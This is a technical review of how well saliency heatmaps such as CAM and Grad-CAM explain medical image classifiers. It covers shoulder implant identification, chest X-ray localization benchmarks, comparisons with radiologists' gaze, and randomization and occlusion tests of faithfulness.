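The scores for C and D are far lower, so the classifier chooses A, with a probability of 0.88. The heatmap for A is hottest on the head, and of the metal parts, the fin is the faintest. The map is accurate, because the head supplied most of A's score and ruled out C and D. But the choice between A and B depended entirely on the fin.

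If B's implant produces the same numbers with A and B swapped, its total is 11 for B and 9 for A. The heatmap for B then has 6 on the head, 3 on the shaft and 2 on the fin, the same as the heatmap for A. A surgeon comparing the two heatmaps could not tell which feature decided the answer.

### Contrasting two makers

The last column of the table suggests a better map. With this type of network, subtracting B's class activation map from A's gives

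*D*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ (*w*ₖᴬ − *w*ₖᴮ) *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

where *w*ₖᴬ and *w*ₖᴮ are the weights of feature map *k* for the two makers. The head and shaft cancel, and only the fin remains. For other networks, Grad-CAM can use the gradient of the difference between the two scores instead of the gradient of one score. This is the same remedy that would fix the heel-fracture maps with two outputs.

The subtraction has to come before the ReLU and any rescaling, while the two maps still share a scale. Keeping the negative values and printing them in a second color also helps, because they mark the evidence for B. With four makers, each answer has three possible contrasts. The contrast with the second-highest-scoring maker is usually the most useful, since that maker is the closest alternative.

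However, a contrast map is as coarse as the grid it is computed from. It would narrow the search to one part of the stem without proving that the shape of the fin mattered.

A researcher could test this directly by editing the image to replace A's square fin with B's rounded one, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the classifier again. In the example, the difference between the scores would change from 2 to −2, and the answer would become B. An edit of the same size on the shaft, where the two implants are identical, would be a control. If both edits changed the answer, the network might be reacting to signs of editing. Metal should be easier to edit convincingly than diseased lung, because it appears as a nearly uniform white shape with a sharp outline.

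None of the shoulder implant studies in the table reports a contrast map or an edit of this kind. The closest precedent is *A Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Implant Texture Types*, an ultrasound study that used both masked images and Grad-CAM to test a classifier of smooth and textured breast implants.

### Where the 597 images came from

If editing the fin has no effect, the classifier might be recognizing the source of the picture. The images came from manufacturers' websites, a University of Washington web page and a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

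A manufacturer's website presumably shows its own products, so any image style particular to Zimmer's site would predict "Zimmer". A clinic's images could also favor certain makers, since surgeons tend to use only a few implants. The UW Shoulder Site has pages for all four makers, which would weaken the link between source and maker for its images. The dataset's description doesn't give the source of each image or the number from each source, so a correlation between source and maker is possible but not established. Researchers have confirmed similar shortcuts in chest X-ray models.

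Urban and colleagues assumed that the images contained no trivial clues, such as color or context, but they don't report testing this. They say that differences in image size, quality and equipment make the task harder. If those differences vary with the implant's manufacturer, though, they would make the task easier by giving the classifier clues to the manufacturer that don't come from the implant itself.

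Common preprocessing preserves some of these differences. Urban and colleagues padded each image with black borders to make it square, so the width of the borders still depends on the original proportions. Sultan and colleagues resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which would have stretched the images by different amounts unless they were cropped or padded first. Most of the originals are no more than 250 pixels long, and differences in blur or compression could remain after either padding or resizing.

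The published results give mixed hints. Random forests, a simpler type of classifier, reached only 56% accuracy in Urban and colleagues' tests. They would probably have done better if border width alone revealed the maker, although the random shifts and rotations used in training would have hidden some of that signal. According to Sivari and colleagues, Karaci cropped each image to the implant before classifying it with a DenseNet-201 and reached 84.76%. Sultan and colleagues got 84.75% with the same type of network on whole images. The training and tests differed, but the similar scores suggest that most of the accuracy doesn't depend on the distant background.

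In the 2021 study's Zimmer example, however, ResNet's heatmap highlighted the background instead of the implant. Sultan and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that ResNet had learned Zimmer implants poorly, but it recognized only eight fewer of them than DenseNet did. If ResNet often identified Zimmer implants correctly from the background, the background contains information about the maker. Running the network again with the implant covered would have shown whether its answer stayed the same.

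Cropping an image or finding that its heatmap highlights the implant doesn't rule out that the network used cues to the image's source. Blur and compression affect the metal too, and are often most visible at its sharp edges. A network that recognized one website's compression could produce a heatmap that neatly outlined the implant.

Simple checks could settle much of this. One is to train a classifier on image width, height, file size and average brightness alone, and another is to train one on images with the implant painted over. If either classifier did clearly better than 49.2%, the collection would contain clues to the maker that have nothing to do with implant design.

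### Checking the answer against the operative record

Unlike in most radiology tasks, the right answer in implant naming is usually on record. Two radiologists can disagree about pneumonia, but the operative report normally states which implant the surgeon put in. Kunze and colleagues took their labels from such reports. The file names of the 597 public images give only the maker, and for the eight reverse brands, four people assigned the labels by looking at the radiographs. Those labels may be right, but if the observers and the network both gave a rare design the same wrong name, the test would count the error as a correct answer.

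Yapıcı's review of AI in joint replacement (*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, 2026) places implant recognition among the tasks with the strongest near-term evidence, partly because people can check the output. But only 27 of the 150 publications with a model that could be assessed tested a finished, unchanged model on outside data.

Testing a shoulder implant classifier on radiographs from a new hospital would address the source problem better than another set of heatmaps. A classifier that relied on the style of certain websites should lose much more accuracy on them than one that recognized the implants. The test images must not already be among the 597. The American Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons' library would be convenient, but some of its images may overlap, because many come from Frederick Matsen and Alexander Bertelsen, whose names also appear on the University of Washington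 site or in its address.

Even a good test against operative records would leave out the patients who most need the classifier, because their records are missing. Their implants may be older or from abroad, and some may be from makers that were not in the network's training data. A network that can output only four makers will still output one of them for such an implant, and its heatmap will probably still cover the implant.

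## Do heatmaps on chest X-rays land on the disease?

Chest disease is a harder test for a heatmap than a shoulder implant because pneumonia or a tumor can appear in many parts of the lungs, while the implant is in the same place on every image. Radiologists have marked such findings on thousands of public chest X-rays, so researchers can measure how often a heatmap highlights the marked area.

CAM has been the usual heatmap method for chest X-ray classifiers since 2017. Wang, Peng and colleagues published heatmaps with the ChestX-ray collection that year, and CheXNet, a DenseNet trained on ChestX-ray14 to detect pneumonia, used CAM to show where it found the disease. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) reports that CAM and Grad-CAM are still the default. Wang and colleagues also released bounding boxes for scoring the heatmaps. Their paper reports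 1,600 boxes on 983 images, but Qiu found only 984 boxes on 880 images in the released file, covering eight of the 14 findings. One radiologist drew each box after seeing the label mined from the report.

### Two ways to score a map

In the pointing game, the hit rate is the share of heatmaps whose brightest pixel lies inside the reference region.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the total area. Studies often measure it using a box drawn around the part of the heatmap above a threshold. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. Some studies instead divide the shared area by the area of the predicted box alone, which favors small boxes.

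Suppose a radiologist draws a box 80 pixels wide and 60 high around a hazy patch of lung, an area of 4,800 pixels. Three heatmaps give three different boxes, each with its peak at the point described:

| Predicted box | Peak | Pointing game | IoU | Shared area / predicted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 × 120, containing the whole reference box | Just outside the reference box | Miss | 4,800 / 19,200 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
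| 40 × 30, entirely inside the reference box | Inside | Hit | 1,200 / 4,800 = 0.25 | 1 |
| 80 × 60, but 48 pixels too far to the left | At its own center, outside the reference box | Miss | 1,920 / 7,680 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

All three boxes have the same IoU, although the first is too large, the second too small and the third in the wrong place. An average IoU therefore doesn't show what kind of mistake the maps make. The pointing game doesn't measure size.

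### The CheXlocalize benchmark

The best-known test of chest heatmaps against radiologists is CheXlocalize, published in 2022, which used CheXpert images. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on 668 test images from 500 patients. To provide a human score to compare with the heatmaps, three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. They knew which findings were present and only had to locate them.

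The CheXlocalize team tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion, on DenseNet-121, and ran three of them on two other convolutional networks. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its IoU was 24.0% lower on average than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Chapagai and colleagues, whose DenseNet was trained on X-rays from a different hospital, reported a similar gap on a subset of these findings, with a hit rate of 0.575 compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

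Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregular findings. For lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, its IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 65.9% below. Across all findings, overlap was higher for larger findings and lower for those that were elongated or less rectangular. A radiologist who reviewed the maps saw that they often spread past anatomical borders and merged separate patches of disease into one, as maps computed on a coarse grid would.

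Good classification didn't guarantee good localization. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and breathing tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the peak of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation it was more than twice as high. This probably has more to do with how the outlines were drawn than with the quality of the maps. Hazy disease has no sharp edge, and Qiu found that the three benchmark radiologists drew smaller regions (a median of 68% of the area) than the two whose outlines served as the reference. A broad heatmap could overlap a generous reference outline better than a radiologist's tighter outline does. On hit rate, Grad-CAM didn't significantly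 beat the radiologists for any finding.

In the benchmark, overlap was also higher when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Some of this correlation may come from the scoring, because the team blanked any map whose predicted probability was below a cutoff. A blank map on an image with the finding has an IoU of zero, so these low-confidence cases would automatically count as low overlap.

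*SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) used the same outlines to compare Grad-CAM with LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through the network to the pixels. Grad-CAM scored best against the outlines, but when the team inspected selected images, they judged the LIME maps the most medically meaningful.

Judging heatmaps by eye also tends to give much more favorable results. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a lung disease classifier and found that 95% matched the expected region completely or partially. But a "partial" match can include widely varying degrees of overlap, and the sample included only correctly classified images. The clinicians also had no mismatched heatmaps for comparison, so we can't tell how many they would have approved by chance.

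### A box that ignores the disease

Chest X-rays all have roughly the same layout, and many diseases have typical locations. An enlarged heart is always near the middle of the image, and fluid usually collects at the bottom of the lungs. A map could therefore score well without responding to where the disease is in a particular patient.

Qiu tested this with a control borrowed from research on photographs. For each heatmap, Qiu drew the predicted box and made three copies of it: one shifted, one placed at random and one at the center of the image. For each finding, the heatmap had to beat the best of the three. Since the copies have the same width and height as the predicted box, only position can make a difference.

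A box counted as correct if its IoU, or the share of the predicted box that lay on the finding, was at least 0.1, which is a lenient standard. On ChestX-ray14, with a DenseNet-121, CAM reached an IoU of 0.1 on 48.4% of boxes, averaged over the eight findings, compared with 37.1% for the control, in which the box was moved off the area the heatmap highlighted. The figures for Grad-CAM were 53.3% and 36.3%. The control therefore achieved much of each method's score.

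For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), a control box the size of CAM's prediction was correct on every image when scored by the share of its area on the finding. Even a perfect map couldn't beat that score, so Qiu excluded cardiomegaly and counted how many of the other seven findings each method won. A win had to be statistically significant in all three trained copies of the network. Qiu repeated the test on CheXlocalize after converting its outlines to boxes, and the radiologists' own regions could be tested the same way there.

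| Collection and measure | CAM | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, share of predicted box | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | No second reader |
| ChestX-ray14, IoU | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | No second reader |
| CheXlocalize, share of predicted box | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| CheXlocalize, IoU | 3 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The total number of findings varies because Qiu dropped any finding that the control already solved. Two other networks gave results in the same range on ChestX-ray14. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8% when scored by the share of the predicted box, slightly below its control's 60.6%.

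The radiologists' column matters because heatmaps can't be judged by a test that nobody can pass. Radiologists passed it more often than the heatmaps did, but the margin depends on the setup. Qiu treated the three benchmark radiologists as the predictors and the other two as the reference. When the roles were reversed, the radiologists' IoU result fell from seven of eight findings to four, only one more than CAM. The comparison also left out 40 cases in which only one group had marked the finding, which made the radiologists' task easier. Across all the variations Qiu tried, radiologists won on four to seven findings.

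The counts for heatmaps are also low partly because each finding in ChestX-ray14 has only 79 to 180 boxes, and because a map has to beat the best of three controls, which is a stricter test than usual. Qiu's simulations suggest that the counts are minimums. Even a weak map can contain real information. Grad-CAM was correct on only 13% of nodules, but it was right in every one of the 7 to 10 cases where its result differed from the control's.

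So a map that fails the control isn't necessarily wrong. If a disease nearly always appears in the same place, the score can't distinguish a map that locates the disease from one that highlights its usual location. Findings that can occur on either side of the chest are more useful for telling the two apart. Effusion, fluid around the lung, often affects only one side, and it alone accounted for 46% of CAM's lead over the control on ChestX-ray14. A follow-up could check whether the heat changes sides when the fluid does.

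### Same map, different score

Qiu also found that routine choices in drawing the box can change a score by more than the choice of heatmap method does.

The first is the threshold. Qiu rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5, a common choice. With DenseNet-121, the median CAM box was 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, and the median Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times. A box with 5.9 times the area can't have an IoU above 0.17, even if it covers the radiologist's box completely, but it can still pass the 0.1 standard.

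The difference between the two methods looks odd at first. Qiu's networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so CAM and Grad-CAM should give the same map apart from the ReLU. The ReLU is probably the explanation. If a CAM runs from −6 to 10, the halfway point is 2. Once the ReLU has removed the negative values, the map runs from 0 to 10 and the halfway point is 5, so fewer cells remain and the box shrinks. Qiu's results at other thresholds fit this explanation:

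| Method | Threshold | Median area, relative to the radiologist's box | IoU of at least 0.1 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.50 | 5.92 | 52.7% | 14.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 | 56.9% | 12.3% |
| CAM | 0.75 | 1.45 | 58.6% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 | 57.8% | 5.3% |

These percentages pool all 984 boxes, so they differ slightly from the averages over findings. At the shared threshold, Grad-CAM seems about four points better than CAM by the lenient standard. When the boxes are about the same size, CAM is ahead by less than one point. A paper that compared the two at 0.5 could easily report an improvement that came from the ReLU and the rescaling.

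No threshold in the table is best for both standards. Smaller boxes did slightly better at an IoU of 0.1 but much worse at 0.5, perhaps because the large boxes happened to fit large findings such as enlarged hearts.

The second choice is how to draw one box when the highlighted pixels form several patches. A researcher can draw it around the largest patch, the patch that contains the peak, or all of them. This choice hardly matters for CAM and Grad-CAM, because their maps usually form one patch. The share of boxes reaching an IoU of 0.1 changed by 2.1 percentage points for CAM and 1.2 for Grad-CAM.

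Results for PACE, Qiu's own method, depended heavily on which patch of the heatmap was scored. PACE multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which measures how unusual each part of the image looks compared with the same part of 1,000 other radiographs. The product often breaks into several patches. When scored on the largest patch, PACE reached an IoU of 0.1 on 63.6% of boxes and beat both older methods. When scored on the patch with the peak, it reached that IoU on only 42.0% and lost to both. Qiu calls this the method's main limitation. Qiu also acknowledges choosing PACE's settings on the same boxes used to score it, because ChestX-ray14 has no separate set for tuning.

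Localization scores from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers give the threshold, the box rule and the typical box size. Qiu found no earlier chest X-ray study that reported a position control.

### Asking a language model to point

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, so it can be asked where a finding is. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-5 and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, in this way. They laid an 8 × 8 grid over each CheXlocalize test image, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. An answer usually counted as a hit if the radiologists' outline covered at least half of the cell. The scores for Grad-CAM and the radiologists came from the original benchmark, with support devices left out.

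| | Average hit rate | Answers in an anatomically implausible place |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% | Not assessed |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 59.9% | Not assessed |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% | 18.0% |
| MedGemma | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Random cell | 11.9% | Not assessed |

Grad-CAM outperformed all three language models, even though its classifier had never been trained to locate anything. The comparison is approximate, because the radiologists and Grad-CAM had to place a point inside the outline, while the language models only had to choose a cell. Showing the models three examples beforehand raised GPT-5's score to 52.1% and MedGemma's to 32.0%. These models are now well behind current ones, and no one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

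The pattern of errors will probably outlast the ranking. GPT-4 did best on findings with a fixed position. It located an enlarged mediastinum, the central part of the chest, 92.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for Grad-CAM, and an enlarged heart 89.1% of the time. But it also tended to choose a central cell for edema, which is in the lungs, so its answer was often over the heart. When Gosai and colleagues removed the randomness from MedGemma's answers, 96.7% of them were one of two neighboring cells. A random cell is too weak a baseline to reveal such habits, and Qiu's central box would be a better one.

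GPT-5's answers varied more with the disease, and its misses were usually near the target or at least in a plausible part of the chest. In one case, however, both GPT models placed a collapsed lung in the shoulder.

A correct cell also doesn't show that the model's diagnosis depends on that part of the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compares the effect of covering the annotated box with the effect of covering a matched box, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. Some systems didn't use the image at all and scored zero on every finding.

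### Where radiologists look

Heatmaps can also be compared with where radiologists look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists who read the same 91 chest X-rays. They turned the recordings into maps of where each radiologist looked and for how long, then measured the correlation between each radiologist's map and the average of the other four. They did the same for Grad-CAM, after combining its maps for all 14 labels into one.

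Radiologists' gaze correlated at 0.632 with that of other radiologists and at most 0.437 with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But an outline of the lung area, with no information about disease, correlated with their gaze at 0.637. Radiologists spend most of their time looking at the middle of the chest, so any map that covers this area will resemble their gaze. *Seeing through experts' eyes* also found this viewing pattern in recordings of 41 images.

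To correct for this, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all images. The lung outline's score then fell to −0.187. The best Grad-CAM version scored 0.029 and the radiologists 0.028, and the team concluded that heatmaps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. That is true on this measure, but both scores are barely above zero. The radiologists' gazes hardly resembled each other after the correction, so a heatmap could match their score with very little similarity. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM 0.529.

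The best Grad-CAM version also gave equal weight to all 14 labels, including findings that the classifier predicted to be absent. This makes sense for imitating gaze, because a radiologist has to check for every disease, but it makes the map less useful for explaining any one prediction.

Gaze isn't a reliable guide to the location of disease. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared gaze recordings with the regions that radiologists had marked for 987 findings. Nearly every recording included at least one look at the marked region, but the peak of the whole gaze map fell inside it only 40.6% of the time. A map of where each finding usually occurs, which used nothing from the patient's image, had its peak inside the region 50.4% of the time.

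Gaze became much more useful when Lee and colleagues combined it with the radiologist's speech. Keeping only the gaze from 1.5 seconds before the sentence that mentioned the finding until the end of that sentence raised the hit rate to 62.1%. Adding the finding's usual location and words such as "left" or "upper" raised it to 79.2%. A fair comparison between gaze and a heatmap for pneumonia would therefore use only the part of the recording about pneumonia, which the 2021 comparison didn't separate out.

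### What a miss proves, and what a hit proves

One objection to these results is that the test is unfair, because the classifiers were trained only on labels such as "effusion", not to outline abnormalities. A network can classify an X-ray correctly from one telltale part of a large abnormality. A heatmap that marked only that part would accurately show what the network used but have a low IoU.

This is a good objection to IoU, especially at high thresholds. It is weaker against the pointing game, where any point inside the region is enough, and against Qiu's control, which requires little overlap and adjusts for the size of the box. Anyone who uses a heatmap as evidence that the model found the lesion is also relying on localization, so they can't dismiss it when the measurements turn out badly.

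A miss can have several causes. The classifier may have used something other than the disease, such as the drain that treats a collapsed lung. It may also have used a legitimate sign that the radiologist didn't outline. For example, radiologists look for a collapsed lung by checking for missing lung markings near the chest wall, which are hard to outline. The heatmap method may have highlighted the wrong area, or its grid may have been too coarse for a small target. The reference region may also be wrong.

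The CheXlocalize team concluded that poor localization can't be blamed on either the model or the heatmap method without further evidence. They considered the worst case to be a sound model that people reject because a faulty method drew its heatmap. The method is a less likely cause for networks on which CAM is exact. Even there, a miss doesn't prove that the network used the wrong part of the image, because each heatmap cell also reflects pixels outside its own square.

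If the heatmap's peak falls outside the disease in four cases out of ten, a doctor can't rely on the map to find the disease, whatever the reason for the misses.

A hit is also weak evidence that a map explains the classifier's decision. Qiu tested the second map used in PACE on its own. This map comes from a network trained without disease labels and contains no information about the classifier's decision, yet it reached an IoU of 0.1 on 50.4% of boxes, averaged over findings, compared with 48.4% for CAM. Combining the two maps improved the overlap further, at least with the largest-patch rule. But when Qiu covered parts of the images to see what changed the classifier's score, the combined map matched the results less well than CAM or Grad-CAM did.

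## Do the highlighted regions match what the model uses?

One heatmap can overlap disease better than another yet reflect the classifier less accurately, as Qiu's combined map, PACE, did. Overlap scores can't detect this because they only compare the heatmap with a radiologist's drawing. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and measure the effect. They can replace the network's weights with random numbers, which should change the heatmap. They can cover parts of the image, and covering the hottest areas should lower the class score most. They can also retrain the network and check whether the new heatmap resembles the old one.

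### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomization tests. The one that most later studies use compares two heatmaps of the same image, one made with the trained weights and one made after replacing them with random numbers. The randomized network can't classify images, so if the heatmap stays the same, it can't explain what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers cumulatively, from last to first, and also one at a time.

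The other test used a new copy of the network, trained on shuffled labels. The copy memorized the labels of more than 95% of its training images, but on new images it did no better than guessing. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested heatmap methods on a large network trained on ImageNet photographs and on smaller ones trained on pictures of digits and clothing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the networks' weights were randomized. Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which maps how much the class score changes with each pixel. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of its values, but the shape of a bird in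 one photograph remained visible in the map.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends partly on how one measures change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so even unrelated ones look somewhat alike.

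CAM should pass the test on a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, because its formula includes the final weights. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the feature maps had weights of 1 and −0.5, and CAM put 4 in the top left cell and −1 in the bottom right. Replacing those weights with random values of −0.3 and 0.8 changes the cells to −1.2 and 1.6. The ReLU then sets the negative value to zero, which leaves heat only in the bottom right.

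Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why an untrained network can produce a tidy map, using a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final sum. A pixel's gradient there depends on the filter and on which of the ReLUs around the pixel are active. In a uniform area of the image, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random. On a shoulder X-ray, the sharpest edges belong to bone and metal, the areas a reader would hope to see highlighted.

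### The same tests on radiographs

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays. They trained an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumothorax on one public collection (10,675 images) and pneumonia on another (14,863 images).

The randomization test used a separate pass mark for each method, equal to the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of the method's maps from the trained network. A method passed if randomizing the whole network left its maps less similar to the originals than that average, which means that randomization had to change a map more than switching to another patient typically would. This adjusts for smooth maps, which resemble each other even without randomization.

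Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by comparing maps from two separately trained copies of Inception-v3, and reproducibility by comparing maps from Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. A method passed each test if the average SSIM between the maps exceeded 0.5. They also compared each method's localization with that of a fixed image, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, which serves the same purpose as a position control. The table gives the result for pneumothorax, then for pneumonia.

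| Method | Localizes better than the average outline | Changes when the network is random | Repeatable after retraining | Reproducible on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail, fail | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | Fail, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail, fail | Pass, pass | Pass, pass | Fail, pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail, fail | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | Fail, fail |
| Plain gradient | Fail, fail | Fail, pass | Fail, fail | Fail, fail |
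| Integrated gradients | Fail, fail | Fail, fail | Fail, fail | Fail, fail |
| XRAI | Pass, pass | Fail, fail | Pass, pass | Fail, pass |

The other two methods, SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, had the same results as the plain gradient. No method passed all four tests on either collection.

XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. It was the only method that located disease better than the average outline, and its maps were the most stable after retraining, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. But its maps changed too little when the network was randomized, so some of what makes them look good must come from the image or the method rather than from what the network learned.

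These results partly contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues. Guided backpropagation failed on photographs but passed on both chest collections, while the plain gradient passed on photographs but failed on pneumothorax. The two studies used different images and pass marks, so a method that passes in one setting can fail in another. A paper can cite the 2018 result as proof that its own Grad-CAM maps are sound only if that result carries over to its network and X-rays.

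The repeatability test used the same 0.5 pass mark for every method, which probably favors smooth maps. Arun and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with networks trained to mark the disease directly. Two such networks agreed with each other much better on pneumothorax, with an SSIM of 0.976, but both had learned from the same outlines of the disease, while the classifiers were trained without any.

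Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the same four criteria to musculoskeletal X-rays with fractures, metal hardware and arthritis. Grad-CAM was one of five methods that passed the randomization test, but no method met all four criteria. When they retrained the network, the old and new maps overlapped with an average IoU of 0.427 to 0.551, depending on the method. The best method came close to the 0.613 overlap between radiologists' boxes. With a different network design, the overlap fell to between 0.250 and 0.502.

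### Small changes that a radiologist wouldn't notice

Randomization destroys the network completely, which does not happen in clinical use. A gentler test changes the image slightly and checks whether the prediction and the heatmap change together. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to seven saliency methods, using 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 7,022 brain MRI images. Grad-CAM was one of the seven, according to the study's summary card, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2025).

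They searched for two kinds of small alterations. The first kind changed the prediction, and a sensitive heatmap should change with it. The second kind changed the heatmap, and if the prediction doesn't change too, the heatmap isn't robust. For each kind, they calculated the correlation between how much the prediction changed and how much the heatmap changed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always change in proportion.

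On the chest X-rays, the highest correlation for any method was 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). Zhang and colleagues also tested a vendor's prototype without access to its internal workings, and lowered its AUROC by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of images identified the altered ones less than 44.8% of the time, so a reader probably couldn't tell from the X-ray itself that it had been altered.

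Part of the low sensitivity may come from how the study measured change. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares maps after each is rescaled to add up to 1. If an alteration halves every cell of a class activation map, the evidence for the finding has halved, but the rescaled map is identical and the divergence is zero. The measure is still relevant to clinical use, because printed heatmaps are usually rescaled in a similar way and a reader wouldn't see the change either.

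The alterations were also deliberate. They show that a prediction and its heatmap can change independently, but not how often this happens with ordinary differences in positioning or exposure.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion tests whether a heatmap matches the network's behavior on a particular image. Qiu divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one square at a time with the image's average brightness and recorded how much the class score changed. These 256 changes form a second map. Qiu then ranked the squares in both maps and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heatmap ordered the squares exactly as occlusion did, and 0 would mean no relation.

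| Network | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |

These are averages over three trained copies of each network and 984 boxes from ChestX-ray14. PACE was the least faithful map for every copy of every network, because its second map comes from a different network and pulls it away from the evidence the classifier used. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for finding the lesion and CAM for explaining the prediction.

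The order was the same on CheXlocalize, with correlations of 0.238 for CAM, 0.197 for Grad-CAM and 0.139 for PACE. Qiu also quotes an earlier study that ran this kind of test on other models. Its Grad-CAM maps scored 0.209 on a DenseNet-121 and 0.170 on a ResNet-50, close to Qiu's values. Attention maps from six medical vision-language models scored between −0.050 and −0.168, so the squares that mattered most tended to rank slightly lower than the others on these maps.

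Correlations of about 0.2 are low for CAM, which divides the class score of these networks exactly among the cells of the last feature maps. But low correlations can reflect the coarse grid and the occlusion test as well as the heatmap. CAM's division of the score doesn't predict how the score changes when part of the image is covered. CAM has only 49 values here, compared with 256 for occlusion, and each cell depends on pixels far outside its own square. Covering a square also creates new edges, which the network may respond to. And if most squares have almost no effect on the score, their ranking is mostly noise.

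The small gap between CAM and Grad-CAM probably comes from Grad-CAM's ReLU, which sets all negative cells to zero. As a result, Grad-CAM can't rank a square that counts strongly against the finding below one that has no effect.

Another common test, deletion, removes pixels from hottest to coldest and plots the model's score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Qiu found no stable ranking of methods on this test. PACE came last on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 but beat Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and CAM and Grad-CAM swapped places between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, used related curves on brain MRI and on chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, and found that random masks sometimes beat established methods. A single good deletion score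 is therefore weak evidence that a map shows what the model uses.

### Are covered images a fair test?

The main objection to occlusion and deletion, as to Score-CAM's masking, is that the altered images look unlike anything the network trained on. If a gray square over healthy lung raises the score for effusion, the covered lung will appear important even though the network was responding to the square itself.

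Researchers can limit the problem by repeating the test with different fills, such as black, gray and a blurred copy of the image. If the squares rank differently when the fill changes, the ranking depends on the fill as well as the anatomy. Researchers can also cover a matched area elsewhere in the chest as a control.

A more realistic edit would change the disease and keep the rest of the X-ray intact. *RoentMod* describes a generative model that adds disease to normal chest X-rays, and compares a classifier's output before and after the edit. The comparison excluded images that readers had judged unrealistic or that contained an unintended disease. Such edits avoid gray squares, but they isolate the effect of the disease only if the generative model changes nothing else that the classifier might respond to.

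Occlusion can also underestimate a region's importance when the image contains a substitute for it. Suppose a network uses global max pooling, as Miranda Bautista and colleagues' does, and a shoulder has two calcium deposits with activations of 10 and 9, so the score is 10. Covering the stronger deposit lowers the score by 1, and covering the weaker one doesn't change it. Covering both lowers the score by 10. Covering them one at a time would therefore make both deposits look unimportant.

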